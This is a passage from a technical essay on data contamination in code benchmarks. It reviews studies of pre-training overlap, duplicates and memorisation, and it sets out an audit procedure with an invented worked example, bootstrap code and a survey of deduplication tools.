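Memorised answers cannot explain the largest difference in the table, the 11 points in translation with prefix tuning. CodeSearchNet contains no C#, so the exposed model was pre-trained on the Java methods but not on their C# translations. Most of the 29,000 extra functions must have been copies of samples from the benchmarks' training sets, which are much larger than the test sets. Pre-training on this code, which is typical of each benchmark, may have helped the exposed model even with test methods that were not in its pre-training data. Pre-training a third version on copies of the training samples alone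 would show how large this effect is.

Another of their experiments does suggest that the models retained information about particular samples. The team froze some of the search model's twelve layers during fine-tuning, so that these layers kept their pre-trained weights. The exposed model's MRR fell by 0.0025 per frozen layer on overlapping queries and by 0.0041 on the rest. For the unexposed model, the drops were almost equal, at 0.0037 and 0.0038. CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder behaved like the exposed model, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.91 between the number of frozen layers and the gap between the two groups of queries. These published models probably also retained some information about the overlapping samples, but the correlations do not show how much it raised their scores.

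A model may not remember a sample it was exposed to. For a method that paints an arrow, the exposed summarisation model wrote "paint the background of the button using the specified colors". For a method named `read`, it reproduced a long comment that ends "subclasses that intend to support efficient single-character input should override this method". Hernández López and colleagues cite this as likely memorisation, since nobody could infer the sentence from the code. However, the sentence comes from Java's documentation and many projects copy it, so the model could have learned it from a different method.

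### Code and comment have to appear together

Pre-training data can contain a method without its comment, or only the comment. In experiments with RoBERTa and GPT-2, Yang and colleagues inserted test samples into the pre-training data in four ways: the input alone, the output alone, both in separate places, and both together. After full fine-tuning, none of the four made a significant difference. Without full fine-tuning, inserting code and comment together raised GPT-2's BLEU score for summarisation by 18 to 36%.

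On TL-CodeSum, RoBERTa scored 39.06 with the test pairs inserted into its pre-training data and 38.68 without them. If TL-CodeSum's training set still contained copies of its test samples, both versions learned many of the answers during fine-tuning, which would hide part of the effect of the inserted pairs. GPT-2 scored only 2.8 on the same data, too low to show much about that effect.

With LLaMA and StarCoder, Yang and colleagues compared samples from the pre-training data with partly renamed versions, using 100 samples for each test. These are the BLEU scores for summarising Java:

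| What the model had seen | LLaMA, original | LLaMA, renamed | StarCoder, original | StarCoder, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 10.60 | 10.95 | 9.99 | 9.73 |
| Code and comment together | 10.11 | 8.77 | 11.60 | 9.92 |

Renaming lowered the scores significantly only when the model had seen the comment with the code. The small changes in the code-only scores could be due to chance. This is some evidence that renaming does not itself make the task harder. The check is imperfect because the team changed a smaller share of the code tokens in the code-only samples for summarisation (14 to 19%) than in the paired ones (23 to 31%).

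Summarisation and search benchmarks made from comments are especially exposed to this kind of overlap, because the comment and the method are next to each other in the original file. But their order may matter, because a Javadoc comment comes before its method. A model that predicts text left to right therefore learns to write the method from the comment, while summarisation requires the reverse. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing functions with a comment just after the signature, where Python programmers put docstrings, so their results may overstate the effect for Java benchmarks such as TL-CodeSum and Funcom.

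### StarCoder's training data and 83 benchmarks

In a much larger search, *LessLeak-Bench*, Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025) compared 83 software engineering benchmarks with the Python, Java and C/C++ files in StarCoder's public pre-training data. This required 1.7 trillion comparisons, so they used MinHash over pairs of neighbouring tokens, with a similarity threshold of 0.7, to find candidate duplicates. Two people then checked each of the roughly 6,700 candidates, and a third settled disagreements.

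Only 1,950 of the pairs were real duplicates. For one Java code review benchmark, MinHash flagged 1,330 pairs and the reviewers rejected all of them. Without their review, the automatic search would have greatly overstated the overlap.

| Language | Benchmarks | Overlapping samples | Average share per benchmark (%) | Share of all samples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 36 | 606 of about 46,000 | 4.8 | 1.3 |
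| Java | 27 | 816 of about 42,000 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| C/C++ | 20 | 108 of about 21,000 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Zhou and colleagues emphasise the averages per benchmark, which give a benchmark with 40 samples the same weight as one with 10,000. Without QuixBugs, a set of 40 short programs to repair, the average overlap for Python falls from 4.8% to 2.0%. As a share of all samples, Java has more overlap than Python.

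A few benchmarks overlapped heavily:

| Benchmark | Task | Overlapping samples | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuixBugs | repairing short programs | 40 of 40 | the training data included a copy of the benchmark |
| BigCloneBench | detecting code with the same function | 508 of 912 (55.7%) | one GitHub project contained 504 of them |
| BugsInPy | repairing Python projects | 55 of 501 (11.0%) | the training data included six of its source projects |
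| CodeEditorBench, Python debugging | correcting code | 38 of 356 (10.7%) | programmers post solutions to LeetCode exercises on GitHub |
| SWE-Bench Verified | resolving reported issues | 53 of 500 (10.6%) | the training data included GitHub issues |

The paper also lists APPS, a collection of programming problems, at 10.8%. But it gives 108 overlapping problems out of 10,000, which is 1.1%.

None of the 83 benchmarks tests code summarisation or code search, and Zhou and colleagues' approach would work poorly for benchmarks made of single methods because it compares each sample with whole files. If a file contains `countMatches` unchanged, every token pair in the method also occurs in the file, so their Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct pairs in the method divided by the number in the file. This reaches 0.7 only if the file has at most 1.43 (1/0.7) times as many distinct pairs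 as the method, so the approach would miss the method in any file with more. This may be why it found no overlap for the 2,000 test samples of Concode, a dataset of Java methods from GitHub. The low averages are therefore weak evidence that method-level benchmarks are free of overlap.

### Are the overlapping problems easier?

Zhou and colleagues compared scores on APPS samples that overlap with the pre-training data and on samples that don't. The 7-billion-parameter version of StarCoder solved 4.4% of the overlapping test problems on the first attempt and 0.9% of the rest. With three attempts, it solved 13.3% of the overlapping problems and 2.2% of the rest.

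They describe this as a score 4.9 times higher, but it depends on very few problems. The percentages are consistent with the model solving six of 45 overlapping problems, each in one of three attempts. That would give 6/45 = 13.3% for three attempts and a third of that, 4.4%, for one. With so few problems, the true rate for three attempts could be anywhere from about 5% to 27%. Even the lower end is above 2.2%, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

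Difficulty is a more plausible alternative explanation. APPS ranges from introductory exercises to competition problems, and many of the overlapping problems were in repositories of LeetCode solutions. Programmers probably post more solutions to popular and easy problems, which a model would also solve more often without having seen them. The comparison does not separate this effect from memorisation. Comparing problems of the same difficulty would help, as would testing a model of similar ability whose training data did not include the overlapping problems.

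### Perplexity does not reveal overlap

When the pre-training data is secret, researchers can only look for signs of overlap in the model's behaviour. One possible sign is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. A model should predict text from its pre-training data better than new text, so overlapping samples should have low perplexity.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether low perplexity identifies the benchmark samples that were in StarCoder's pre-training data. They ranked 1,300 samples by perplexity, half of which were in that data, and checked how many of those with the lowest values were among that half. In most cases, the share was between 40 and 50%, no better than picking samples at random.

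The test was difficult because the samples that did not overlap were mostly ones that MinHash had flagged and people had rejected. They resembled the training data, so the model may have found them almost as predictable as the overlapping ones. The samples also came from many different benchmarks, and perplexity depends on the kind of text as well as on whether the model has seen it. Even so, the result does not support using a simple perplexity cutoff to clean a benchmark.

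### The same task in different code

Neither MinHash nor exact matching finds semantic duplicates. For example, one problem in MBPP is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The public pre-training data of the language model Olmo 3 contains a function that does this with different names and a different algorithm.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for such duplicates in a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pre-training data and in all the data from its later training stages:

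1. An embedding model turned each training text and each benchmark problem into a vector.
2. For each problem, the researchers took the 100 closest texts from each of five parts of the training data.
3. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged whether learning to solve the training example would be enough to solve the test problem.
4. A larger Gemini model checked the pairs that the first one had accepted.

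They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of their problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Their broad definition of a duplicate includes training examples that solve a more general problem.

Counting every problem that has at least one duplicate also makes the result sensitive to the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly accepted 1% of pairs, checking 100 candidates per problem would produce at least one false duplicate for 63% of problems. In a hand-checked sample, the first judge accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates, and the second check was meant to reduce these errors. The MBPP result is more reliable, because about 40% of the closest 0.1% of matches were duplicates. A safer figure for Codeforces is 28.4%, the share of problems whose closest match was a duplicate.

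Standard filters find few of these duplicates. The researchers tried seven, including those that AI companies describe in their model reports. Together, the seven filters removed 10.9% of the Codeforces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. Olmo's developers had already filtered their data, so the remaining duplicates were probably harder to find than average.

To test the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the MBPP problems, with worked answers written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested Olmo 3 on both halves and on HumanEval. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

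| Added training data | MBPP, duplicated half | MBPP, other half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not given | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Similar texts that are not duplicates | not applicable | 48.8 | 53.1 |

Exact duplicates mainly helped with the problems they copied. Semantic duplicates helped about equally with both halves of MBPP, and more with HumanEval. The gain on the half of MBPP that was not duplicated is uncertain, because each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points.

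The paper's title refers to "shallow generalization", meaning gains that extend to the rest of a benchmark but not to related benchmarks. The results for code differ, because training on semantic duplicates of MBPP also improved scores on HumanEval. A model that learns to flatten lists from someone else's function has learned a useful skill, so it is debatable whether all semantic duplicates should count as contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues also trained models on duplicates at the rate they had estimated for real training data, but that experiment used a test of reasoning about stories, not code.

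### Rewording a problem without changing the task

A memorised problem may be harder for a model to recognise when its wording changes. Xue and colleagues tested this on the contest problems for CoREB. OpenAI's o1 model drafted new versions with different names, stories and examples but the same task, and people checked them. The team also rewrote the test cases and confirmed that correct solutions still passed.

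Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in late 2025, then wrote solutions to the original and reworded problems in five programming languages. The table shows the percentage of solutions that passed all tests.

| Model | Contest dates | Original | Reworded | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | September 2024 to January 2025 | 42.6 | 34.0 | −8.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | January to April 2025 | 37.6 | 31.1 | −6.5 |
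| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2024 to January 2025 | 34.7 | 22.4 | −12.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January to April 2025 | 28.5 | 30.3 | +1.7 |

Xue and colleagues attribute the drops to memorisation. Claude's results support this, because its score fell only on the older problems. If rewording had made the problems harder, its score should have fallen on the newer ones too. However, Claude's training data extends to July 2025 and could include the newer problems as well, which makes the explanation less certain. Xue and colleagues rely on an earlier date, January 2025, up to which Anthropic considers the model's knowledge reliable.

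Gemini's results are harder to explain by memorisation. Its knowledge also ends in January 2025, yet its score fell by 6.5 points on problems that mostly appeared later. Rewording may have made the problems harder for Gemini, or the new tests may have been stricter. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriting removed some solutions that had passed only because the original tests were weak. If such causes also lowered Gemini's score by the same amount on the older problems, memorisation would account for only about two of the 8.6 points it lost there.

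The experiment measured only how well models write programs. The embedding models that CoREB ranks may also have seen the original problems, but comparing pass rates cannot show whether this affects how well they search for programs.

A rewording test can also miss memorisation, so a small drop in score after rewording does not prove that a model had never seen the problems. *CleanScore* (2026), which is not specific to code, deliberately exposed models to test items and then compared their scores on the original wording and on new wording. The comparison missed between about half and all of the effect of exposure. One model had learned nearly a fifth of the leaked items but did slightly worse on their original wording than on the new one. This can happen because a model that has learned an answer, and not just a sequence of words, can still use it after the question is reworded.

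### Tasks that a model can solve only if it has seen the answer

The clearest way to measure the effect of exposure is to control which samples a model sees. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) does this with 2,048 new tasks in Python and SQL, a database language. In each task, one value is missing from the program, and the model chooses it from four options. For example, a task might ask for all orders above the limit registered under a certain code name and offer four possible limits. The correct option can't be inferred from the task, so a model that has never seen the answer can only guess and should be right 25% of the time.

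Singh divided the tasks for each language into two halves and trained two LoRA adapters for each model, one on the answers to each half. For every task, one adapter had seen the answer and the other had not. This rules out differences in difficulty, because both adapters solve the same task. The models were Mistral 7B and the newer Gemma 4 31B. Singh also tested them on paraphrased tasks and on versions with a different database or program structure. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and the gain from exposure in percentage points.

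| Model | Language | Not exposed | Exposed | Gain | Gain after paraphrasing | Gain after changing the structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | SQL | 24.8 | 28.1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.7 | 31.9 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | SQL | 25.0 | 35.7 | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 25.0 | 29.2 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

Exposure to benchmark samples raised the score in every case, and all the 95% confidence intervals for the gain exclude zero. Paraphrasing hardly changed the gain, so a test like CoREB's would have missed nearly all of it.

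The size of the gains is weak evidence about score inflation on ordinary benchmarks. Each adapter was fine-tuned on every answer 64 times, in two formats, whereas a benchmark sample may occur only once among millions of pre-training files. Singh also ran the adapters at 28 to 44% of full strength, and a different setting would probably give different gains. The confidence intervals do not account for variation between training runs.

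Seeing benchmark samples in pre-training can also help a model differently in summarisation than in these tasks. A model can usually infer part of a comment from the code, so it depends less on having seen the answer. But BLEU rewards the programmer's exact wording, which a model is much more likely to reproduce if it has seen the comment. To measure the effect of exposure, researchers could pre-train two models on opposite halves of a set of new code-comment pairs and score both models on all the pairs. They could also have both models rank the code for each comment to measure the effect on search. No experiment of this kind appears to have been published for summarisation or search.

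## How to audit a code benchmark before trusting its scores

To audit a benchmark, the auditor looks for test samples that could distort a model's score, such as copies of training samples, and measures how much they change the score. The auditor scores the same model outputs twice, once on the full test set and once without the defective samples. The audit requires the training and test sets, the source files they came from, and the model's output for every test sample. A published average is not enough because it does not show how the model did on the copies alone.

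### The eight steps

| Step | Input | Output | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the intended use | a description of the code that users will give the model | written rules for which samples belong in the test | someone adjusts the rules after seeing the scores |
| 2. Compare the samples with the raw source | processed samples and the original files | samples whose code or comment lost or gained text in processing | the original files have changed or disappeared |
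| 3. Check the split | project, file and date of each sample | test samples from projects that are also in the training set | a renamed project looks like a new one |
| 4. Find exact duplicates across the sets, then near-duplicates | code from both sets, normalised in the same way | groups of copies, with their similarity | the detector skips short methods or misses renamed variables |
| 5. Flag empty, auto-generated and damaged samples | code and comments of the test set | one flag for each kind of defect | a rule misses unusual cases or flags good samples |
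| 6. Check pre-training overlap | the model's pre-training data, if public | test samples that also occur there, with or without their comments | comparing single methods with whole files hides the overlap |
| 7. Check random samples by hand | flagged and unflagged samples, each next to its closest match | error rates and corrected flags | a small sample misses rare errors |
| 8. Score the same outputs on each subset | one set of model outputs and the final flags | scores on the full set, the clean subset and the flagged subset | someone retrains the model or changes the scoring program in between |

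It is best to run every check on every sample and record the results as flags, without deleting anything. The auditor can then change a threshold without starting again.

The auditor first establishes the intended use, because it determines what counts as a defect and, as Allamanis notes, how large a copied passage must be to count as a duplicate. If the benchmark consists of single methods, the auditor compares methods rather than files. If users will often submit copied code, the auditor keeps the copies in the test and scores them separately.

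A split by date also needs a duplicate search. Allamanis points out that a programmer may copy old code into a new file, so the test set can contain training code even though all the training files are older.

Auditors should also count the samples that a tool could not process. Allamanis's detector analysed only 112,000 files of JavaScript-150k because the parser failed on the others. Those files may contain just as many copies, so auditors should not assume they are free of duplicates.

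As a quick first check for pre-training overlap, Zhou and colleagues suggest searching the repository names in the training data for benchmark names. This would have found the copy of QuixBugs in StarCoder's data, because the repository was called "PatrickShaw/QuixBugs". Searching for single methods takes more work, since the auditor first has to split the pre-training files into methods. If the developer keeps the data secret, the auditor can only record the overlap as unknown, not as absent.

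### An invented test set of 1,000 samples

Suppose a company wants a model that suggests comments for new Java methods in unfamiliar projects. It finds a benchmark with 8,000 training and 1,000 test method-comment pairs, supposedly split by project. The test set should exclude copies and methods from projects in the training set. The company also excludes getters and similar routine methods, because its programmers do not comment them.

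The table counts each sample only once, at the first check that flagged it.

| Check | Newly flagged | Unflagged samples left |
|---|---|---|
| Comment cut off or full of tags, compared with the raw source | 40 | 960 |
| Project also in the training set, under an older name | 30 | 930 |
| Exact duplicate in the training set | 110 | 820 |
| Near-duplicate in the training set | 70 | 750 |
| Empty method | 10 | 740 |
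| Auto-generated method | 50 | 690 |
| Code and comment in the model's pre-training data | 10 | 680 |

Two people then check 100 of the 320 flagged samples and 100 of the 680 unflagged ones. They see each method next to the most similar method in the training set.

They find six errors among the flagged samples and none among the 100 unflagged samples. All six errors are among the 22 supposed near-duplicates in their selection, so they check all 70 near-duplicates and find that 20 are merely similar methods. They return these 20 to the clean subset, which now has 700 samples.

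Zhou and colleagues' labelling scheme is a good model for this step. Two people independently sorted each pair into one of four classes: unrelated, related but not duplicates, equivalent in meaning, or exact copies. A third person settled disagreements. The first two agreed almost perfectly on which pairs were duplicates (Cohen's kappa of 0.96). Only 28% of the pairs that MinHash flagged were real duplicates, and this share varied greatly between benchmarks. An auditor should therefore calculate the error rate separately for each kind of flag.

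### What 100 correct samples can show

Finding no errors in 100 samples does not mean that there are none. If a share p of the unflagged samples were wrong, the probability of drawing 100 correct ones would be about (1 − p)^100. The upper limit at the 95% confidence level is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^100 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295
```

If a check of 100 samples finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of samples checked, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 samples without an error. A single error in 100 samples would raise the limit to 4.7%.

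In the example, 3% of the 680 unflagged samples is about 20. The limit covers only errors that the checkers would recognise. If the search for similar methods misses a copy because someone renamed its variables, the checkers see an unrelated method and accept the sample.

### Scores on the full, clean and flagged sets

The company now scores one set of model outputs with sentence-level BLEU. The last column shows each group's effect on the full score, which is the group's share of the test set times the difference between its average score and the clean subset's average of 25.

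| Group | Samples | Average BLEU | Effect on the full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged comment | 40 | 20 | −0.20 |
| Project in the training set | 30 | 40 | +0.45 |
| Exact duplicate | 110 | 90 | +7.15 |
| Near-duplicate | 50 | 70 | +2.25 |
| Empty method | 10 | 20 | −0.05 |
| Auto-generated method | 50 | 42 | +0.85 |
| Pre-training overlap | 10 | 30 | +0.05 |
| All flagged samples | 300 | 60 | +10.50 |
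| Clean subset | 700 | 25 | |
| Full test set | 1,000 | 35.5 | |

The full score is 10.5 points higher than the clean one, and exact duplicates account for about two thirds of the difference. Damaged comments lower the score slightly, so removing only those would have raised the company's reported score. The company should not repair these comments at this stage, because changing the reference texts would change the scores for a different reason. Retraining the model would do the same, as the table of four training and test combinations showed.

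A different selection of 1,000 methods would have given a somewhat different result. A bootstrap estimates this variation by drawing 1,000 samples at random from the test set, with replacement, so that some occur several times and others not at all. It calculates the difference between the full and clean scores for this new set, and repeats the process many times. The middle 95% of the differences form the confidence interval. In Python, with one score and one true-or-false flag per sample:

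```python
import numpy as np

rng = np.random.default_rng(1)
differences = []
for _ in range(10_000):
    i = rng.integers(0, len(score), len(score))
    s, f = score[i], flagged[i]
    differences.append(s.mean() - s[~f].mean())
print(np.percentile(differences, [2.5, 97.5]))
```

Each bootstrap draw keeps a sample's score and flag together because the full set contains the clean subset, so the two averages are not independent. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 in the clean subset and 32 among the flagged samples, the usual large-sample formula gives a standard error of 0.80 and an interval from about 8.9 to 12.1. A bootstrap should closely match this. The interval is well above zero, so the inflation is clearly more than chance.

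However, the interval assumes that all the flags are correct. If the 20 errors that the hand check could have missed were all copies with an average score of 90, the true clean score would be (17,500 − 1,800) / 680, or 23.1, and the inflation would be 12.4 points, which is outside the interval. Checking more samples by hand would therefore improve this audit more than enlarging the test set.

Methods from the same project tend to get similar scores, so drawing individual methods can make the interval too narrow. Drawing whole projects avoids this. Corpus-level BLEU has to be recalculated from the word matches in each draw. In code search, the candidate pool should stay the same size for both scores.

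### A search program as an alarm

Auditors can look for signs of duplicates before they build a detector. Allamanis recommends testing a simple memorisation algorithm alongside the neural models, such as a nearest-neighbour program like NNGen, which reuses the comment from the most similar method in the training data. If the algorithm does "too well" compared with widely used models, the data may contain duplicates, though he gives no threshold for "too well".

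In the invented benchmark, such a program might score 28 on the full test set and 12 on the clean subset, while the model scores 35.5 and 25. The program's full-set score is suspiciously close to the model's, and its sharp fall on the clean subset confirms that the score came mainly from copies.

A program that copies existing comments can beat neural models even when a benchmark has hardly any duplicates. In the retraining experiment by Shi, Mu and colleagues, NNGen beat the neural models NCS and Rencos on BLEU-4 on the cleaned version of Funcom, from which CAT had deleted the exact duplicates. On BLEU-1, which counts only single words, both neural models did better, scoring 30.53 and 27.92 to NNGen's 24.58. A copied comment is a complete sentence by a programmer, so it can match long stock phrases even if it describes the wrong method. It is therefore worth comparing the copying program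 with the models on more than one measure.

An auditor can learn more from individual samples than from the average score. The auditor can list the test samples for which the retrieved comment matches the reference exactly, then compare each test method with the retrieved one. Some pairs will be copies that the duplicate detector missed, and others will be unrelated methods whose comments use the same stock phrase.

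### Weighting copies instead of deleting them

Deleting all but one member of each group of copies throws away the small differences between near-duplicates. Allamanis suggests an alternative, which is to give each sample a weight of 1/c, where c is the number of copies in its group. The group then counts as much as one ordinary sample:

```
weighted score = (1/M) × Σ f(x_i) / c_i
```

The sum runs over all samples, and M is the number of distinct ones. Suppose a test set contains three near-duplicates with scores of 80, 90 and 100 and two other methods with scores of 20 and 40. The plain average is 330/5, or 66. The weighted score is (80/3 + 90/3 + 100/3 + 20 + 40) / 3, or 50. Keeping only one of the near-duplicates would give 46.7, 50 or 53.3, depending on which one the auditor kept.

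Using the same weights in the training loss lets a model learn from all the variants without giving them extra influence. Allamanis notes that these variants may help a model handle small changes.

Weighting does not correct for duplicates shared between the training and test sets. If a test method has a copy in the training set but appears only once in the test set, it keeps its full weight. Counting copies across both sets would halve that weight, but the model would still have been trained on the answer. These samples need a separate score or a weight of zero. In code search, weighting the queries also leaves the copies in the candidate pool, where they compete with the correct answer.

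### When the filters are too strict

Each filter also makes the test set smaller. With 700 clean samples and a standard deviation of 25, the 95% confidence interval for the clean score is about ±1.9 points. With 100 samples, it would be about ±4.9 points, which is too wide to distinguish between most competing models.

The samples left after filtering may also no longer represent users' code. A low similarity threshold removes many ordinary methods that happen to use common names. To detect this, the auditor can compare the clean subset with the full set by method length, comment length and number of projects. The auditor can then repeat the scoring with two or three thresholds to see how much the clean score depends on the choice of filter.

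CAT's results for CodeSearchNet Java show why an audit should check the number of deletions. CAT deleted 29.2% of the pairs, but its published rules require deletion for at most 11.3%. It therefore seems to have deleted many pairs with leftover HTML tags, which it was supposed to repair. Such tags may be more common in carefully formatted documentation, such as that of large libraries. If so, a test on the remaining pairs would underrepresent that kind of code.

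### Available tools

Allamanis's detector finds near-duplicates in C#, Java, JavaScript and Python. It takes a file containing a name and a list of identifiers and literals for each piece of code, and returns a list of groups of near-duplicates. The tool is still available but shows little sign of active development. In its repository, Microsoft's *Near-Duplicate Code Detector* (2018), the detection code last changed in March 2020 and the programs that prepare the input last changed in April 2021. Later changes, up to June 2023, were to policy files. A May 2025 index entry for Microsoft's *near-duplicate-code-detector* lists another push about seven months earlier and seven open issues.

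Microsoft's *DPU Utilities*, a Python package, includes a faster but approximate duplicate detector, run with the command `deduplicationcli`. Parts of the package are old, and its developers have not tested its TensorFlow models with version 2.0. A later script under Allamanis's GitHub name, mallamanis, uses MinHash with a threshold of 0.85 and a minimum length of 10 tokens instead of 20. The lower minimum helps with short methods, but the script's page shows no activity after December 2022.

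Allamanis also published lists of the duplicates he found in ten collections of code. The lists remain valid for anyone using the same version of a collection, but they do not cover Funcom, TL-CodeSum or CodeSearchNet.

Shi, Mu and colleagues released CAT together with cleaned versions of their four datasets. CAT is the only one of these tools that looks for empty methods and damaged comments. There is no clear sign that anyone still maintains it. Its comparison with the raw source also needs the original files, which an auditor may have to collect again.

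For larger collections, Zhou and colleagues used the MinHash code from BigCode (2022), the project that developed StarCoder. As of July 2025, the code's repository had 16 open issues and had not changed since August 2024. Mou's *text-dedup*, a related collection of scripts, seems more up to date, since version 0.4.1 requires Python 3.12 or later. But Mou does not intend it as a general-purpose library, because the right method depends on the data. He encourages users to read a script before they run it.

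Zhou and colleagues also offer LessLeak-Bench, a version of their 83 benchmarks without the overlapping samples. They removed only samples that overlap with StarCoder's data, so the remaining ones may still overlap with other models' training data.

An old tool may still work well, but testing it on known copies first is sensible. For example, an auditor can run it on data that includes the three altered copies of `countMatches` from the section on detection. With its usual thresholds, Allamanis's detector should find the copy with different formatting and the one with an added line, but miss the one with two renamed variables. Any other result suggests a problem with the tool or the input.

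### Decontamination in K2-Horizon

Developers of language models can also remove benchmark samples from the training data, which they call decontamination. A recent example is *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six language models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. The team searched all its training data with a modified version of decon, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI:

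1. Split each benchmark item into a question, an answer and, if there is one, a passage of text. A document that contains only the question then scores lower than one that contains the whole item.
2. Build an index of all sequences of eight tokens in the questions. The tool's default is five, but longer sequences produce fewer chance matches.
3. Look for these sequences in each training document, and extend every match token by token.
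4. Score the overlap. Rare sequences count more than common ones, and short items have to match more closely.
5. Delete the whole document if its score is 0.85 or higher.

The team searched for matches to 208 benchmarks but deleted them only for the 18 on which it reports results. It removed 88,625 documents with 197,149 matches, and was still cleaning two more datasets when it compiled these figures. Most matches were nearly exact, with 172,000 scoring at least 0.95. General knowledge tests accounted for most of the matches. Among the code benchmarks, Codeforces problems had 3,826 matches, HumanEval+ (a version of HumanEval with more tests) had 353 and BigCodeBench had 4.

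This reporting is unusually detailed. It gives the tool, the threshold, and the number of matches and deleted documents for each benchmark, and the team logged every deletion. But the figures do not show how much of each benchmark was in the training data, because each match pairs one document with one benchmark item. The 353 matches for HumanEval+ could involve all 164 of its problems or only a few that appear in many documents. The share of deleted documents does not show this either. It was at most 0.026% in any dataset, but a few hundred documents are enough to contain a whole benchmark of this size.

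The K2 Team states that the search will not find paraphrased or translated items. This is a serious limitation for these models because about 10 trillion tokens of their pre-training data are synthetic. About three quarters of the tokens the team kept from public web datasets are rephrased texts, translations and question-answer pairs that language models wrote from web pages. If one of those pages contained a benchmark problem, a reworded version could still be in the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues found with Olmo 3 that standard filters miss most such duplicates.

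The section on decontamination doesn't compare scores from models trained with and without the deleted documents. For a large model, measuring the effect of those documents directly would take a second, very expensive training run. But the team could measure it on its smallest model, or search the training data for reworded versions of the test problems and score the affected problems separately.

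Anyone who tests these models on a benchmark outside the 18, such as CodeSearchNet, has to check for overlap with the training data themselves. They can do this because the team released its own pre-training data and named the public datasets it added.

### What a paper should report

Readers can judge a score only if they know how it was calculated. For BLEU, this includes the level (sentence or corpus), the smoothing method and the software version. Shi, Wang and colleagues recommend sentence-level BLEU with smoothing method 4, computed with NLTK 3.6, and have published a toolbox with all six variants they compared.

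Papers should also describe how they prepared the code. Shi, Wang and colleagues tested 16 combinations of four common operations: replacing strings and numbers with placeholders, splitting identifiers into words, removing punctuation, and converting everything to lower case. On TL-CodeSum without copies in the test set, NCS scored from 11.12 to 13.67 depending on the combination, a larger difference than that between many competing models.

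If possible, authors should also publish the model's output for every test sample and the list of flagged samples. Others can then measure the effect of copies without training a model, as Allamanis did for docstring prediction. For the invented benchmark, the complete entry could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | comments for new Java methods in unfamiliar projects |
| Measure | sentence-level BLEU, smoothing method 4, NLTK 3.6 |
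| Code preparation | identifiers split, lower case, strings and numbers replaced |
| Split | by project, 8,000 training and 1,000 test pairs |
| Duplicate search | exact, then Jaccard similarity above 0.8 (sets) and 0.7 (multisets); methods with fewer than 20 identifiers and literals compared only exactly |
| Removed from the test set | 110 exact duplicates, 50 near-duplicates, 50 auto-generated methods, 40 damaged comments, 30 methods from a shared project, 10 empty methods, 10 with pre-training overlap |
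| Hand check | no errors in 100 unflagged samples; 20 of 70 near-duplicate flags wrong and corrected |
| Score before and after | 35.5 on all 1,000 samples, 25.0 on the 700 clean ones |
| Difference | 10.5 points, 95% confidence interval 8.9 to 12.1 |
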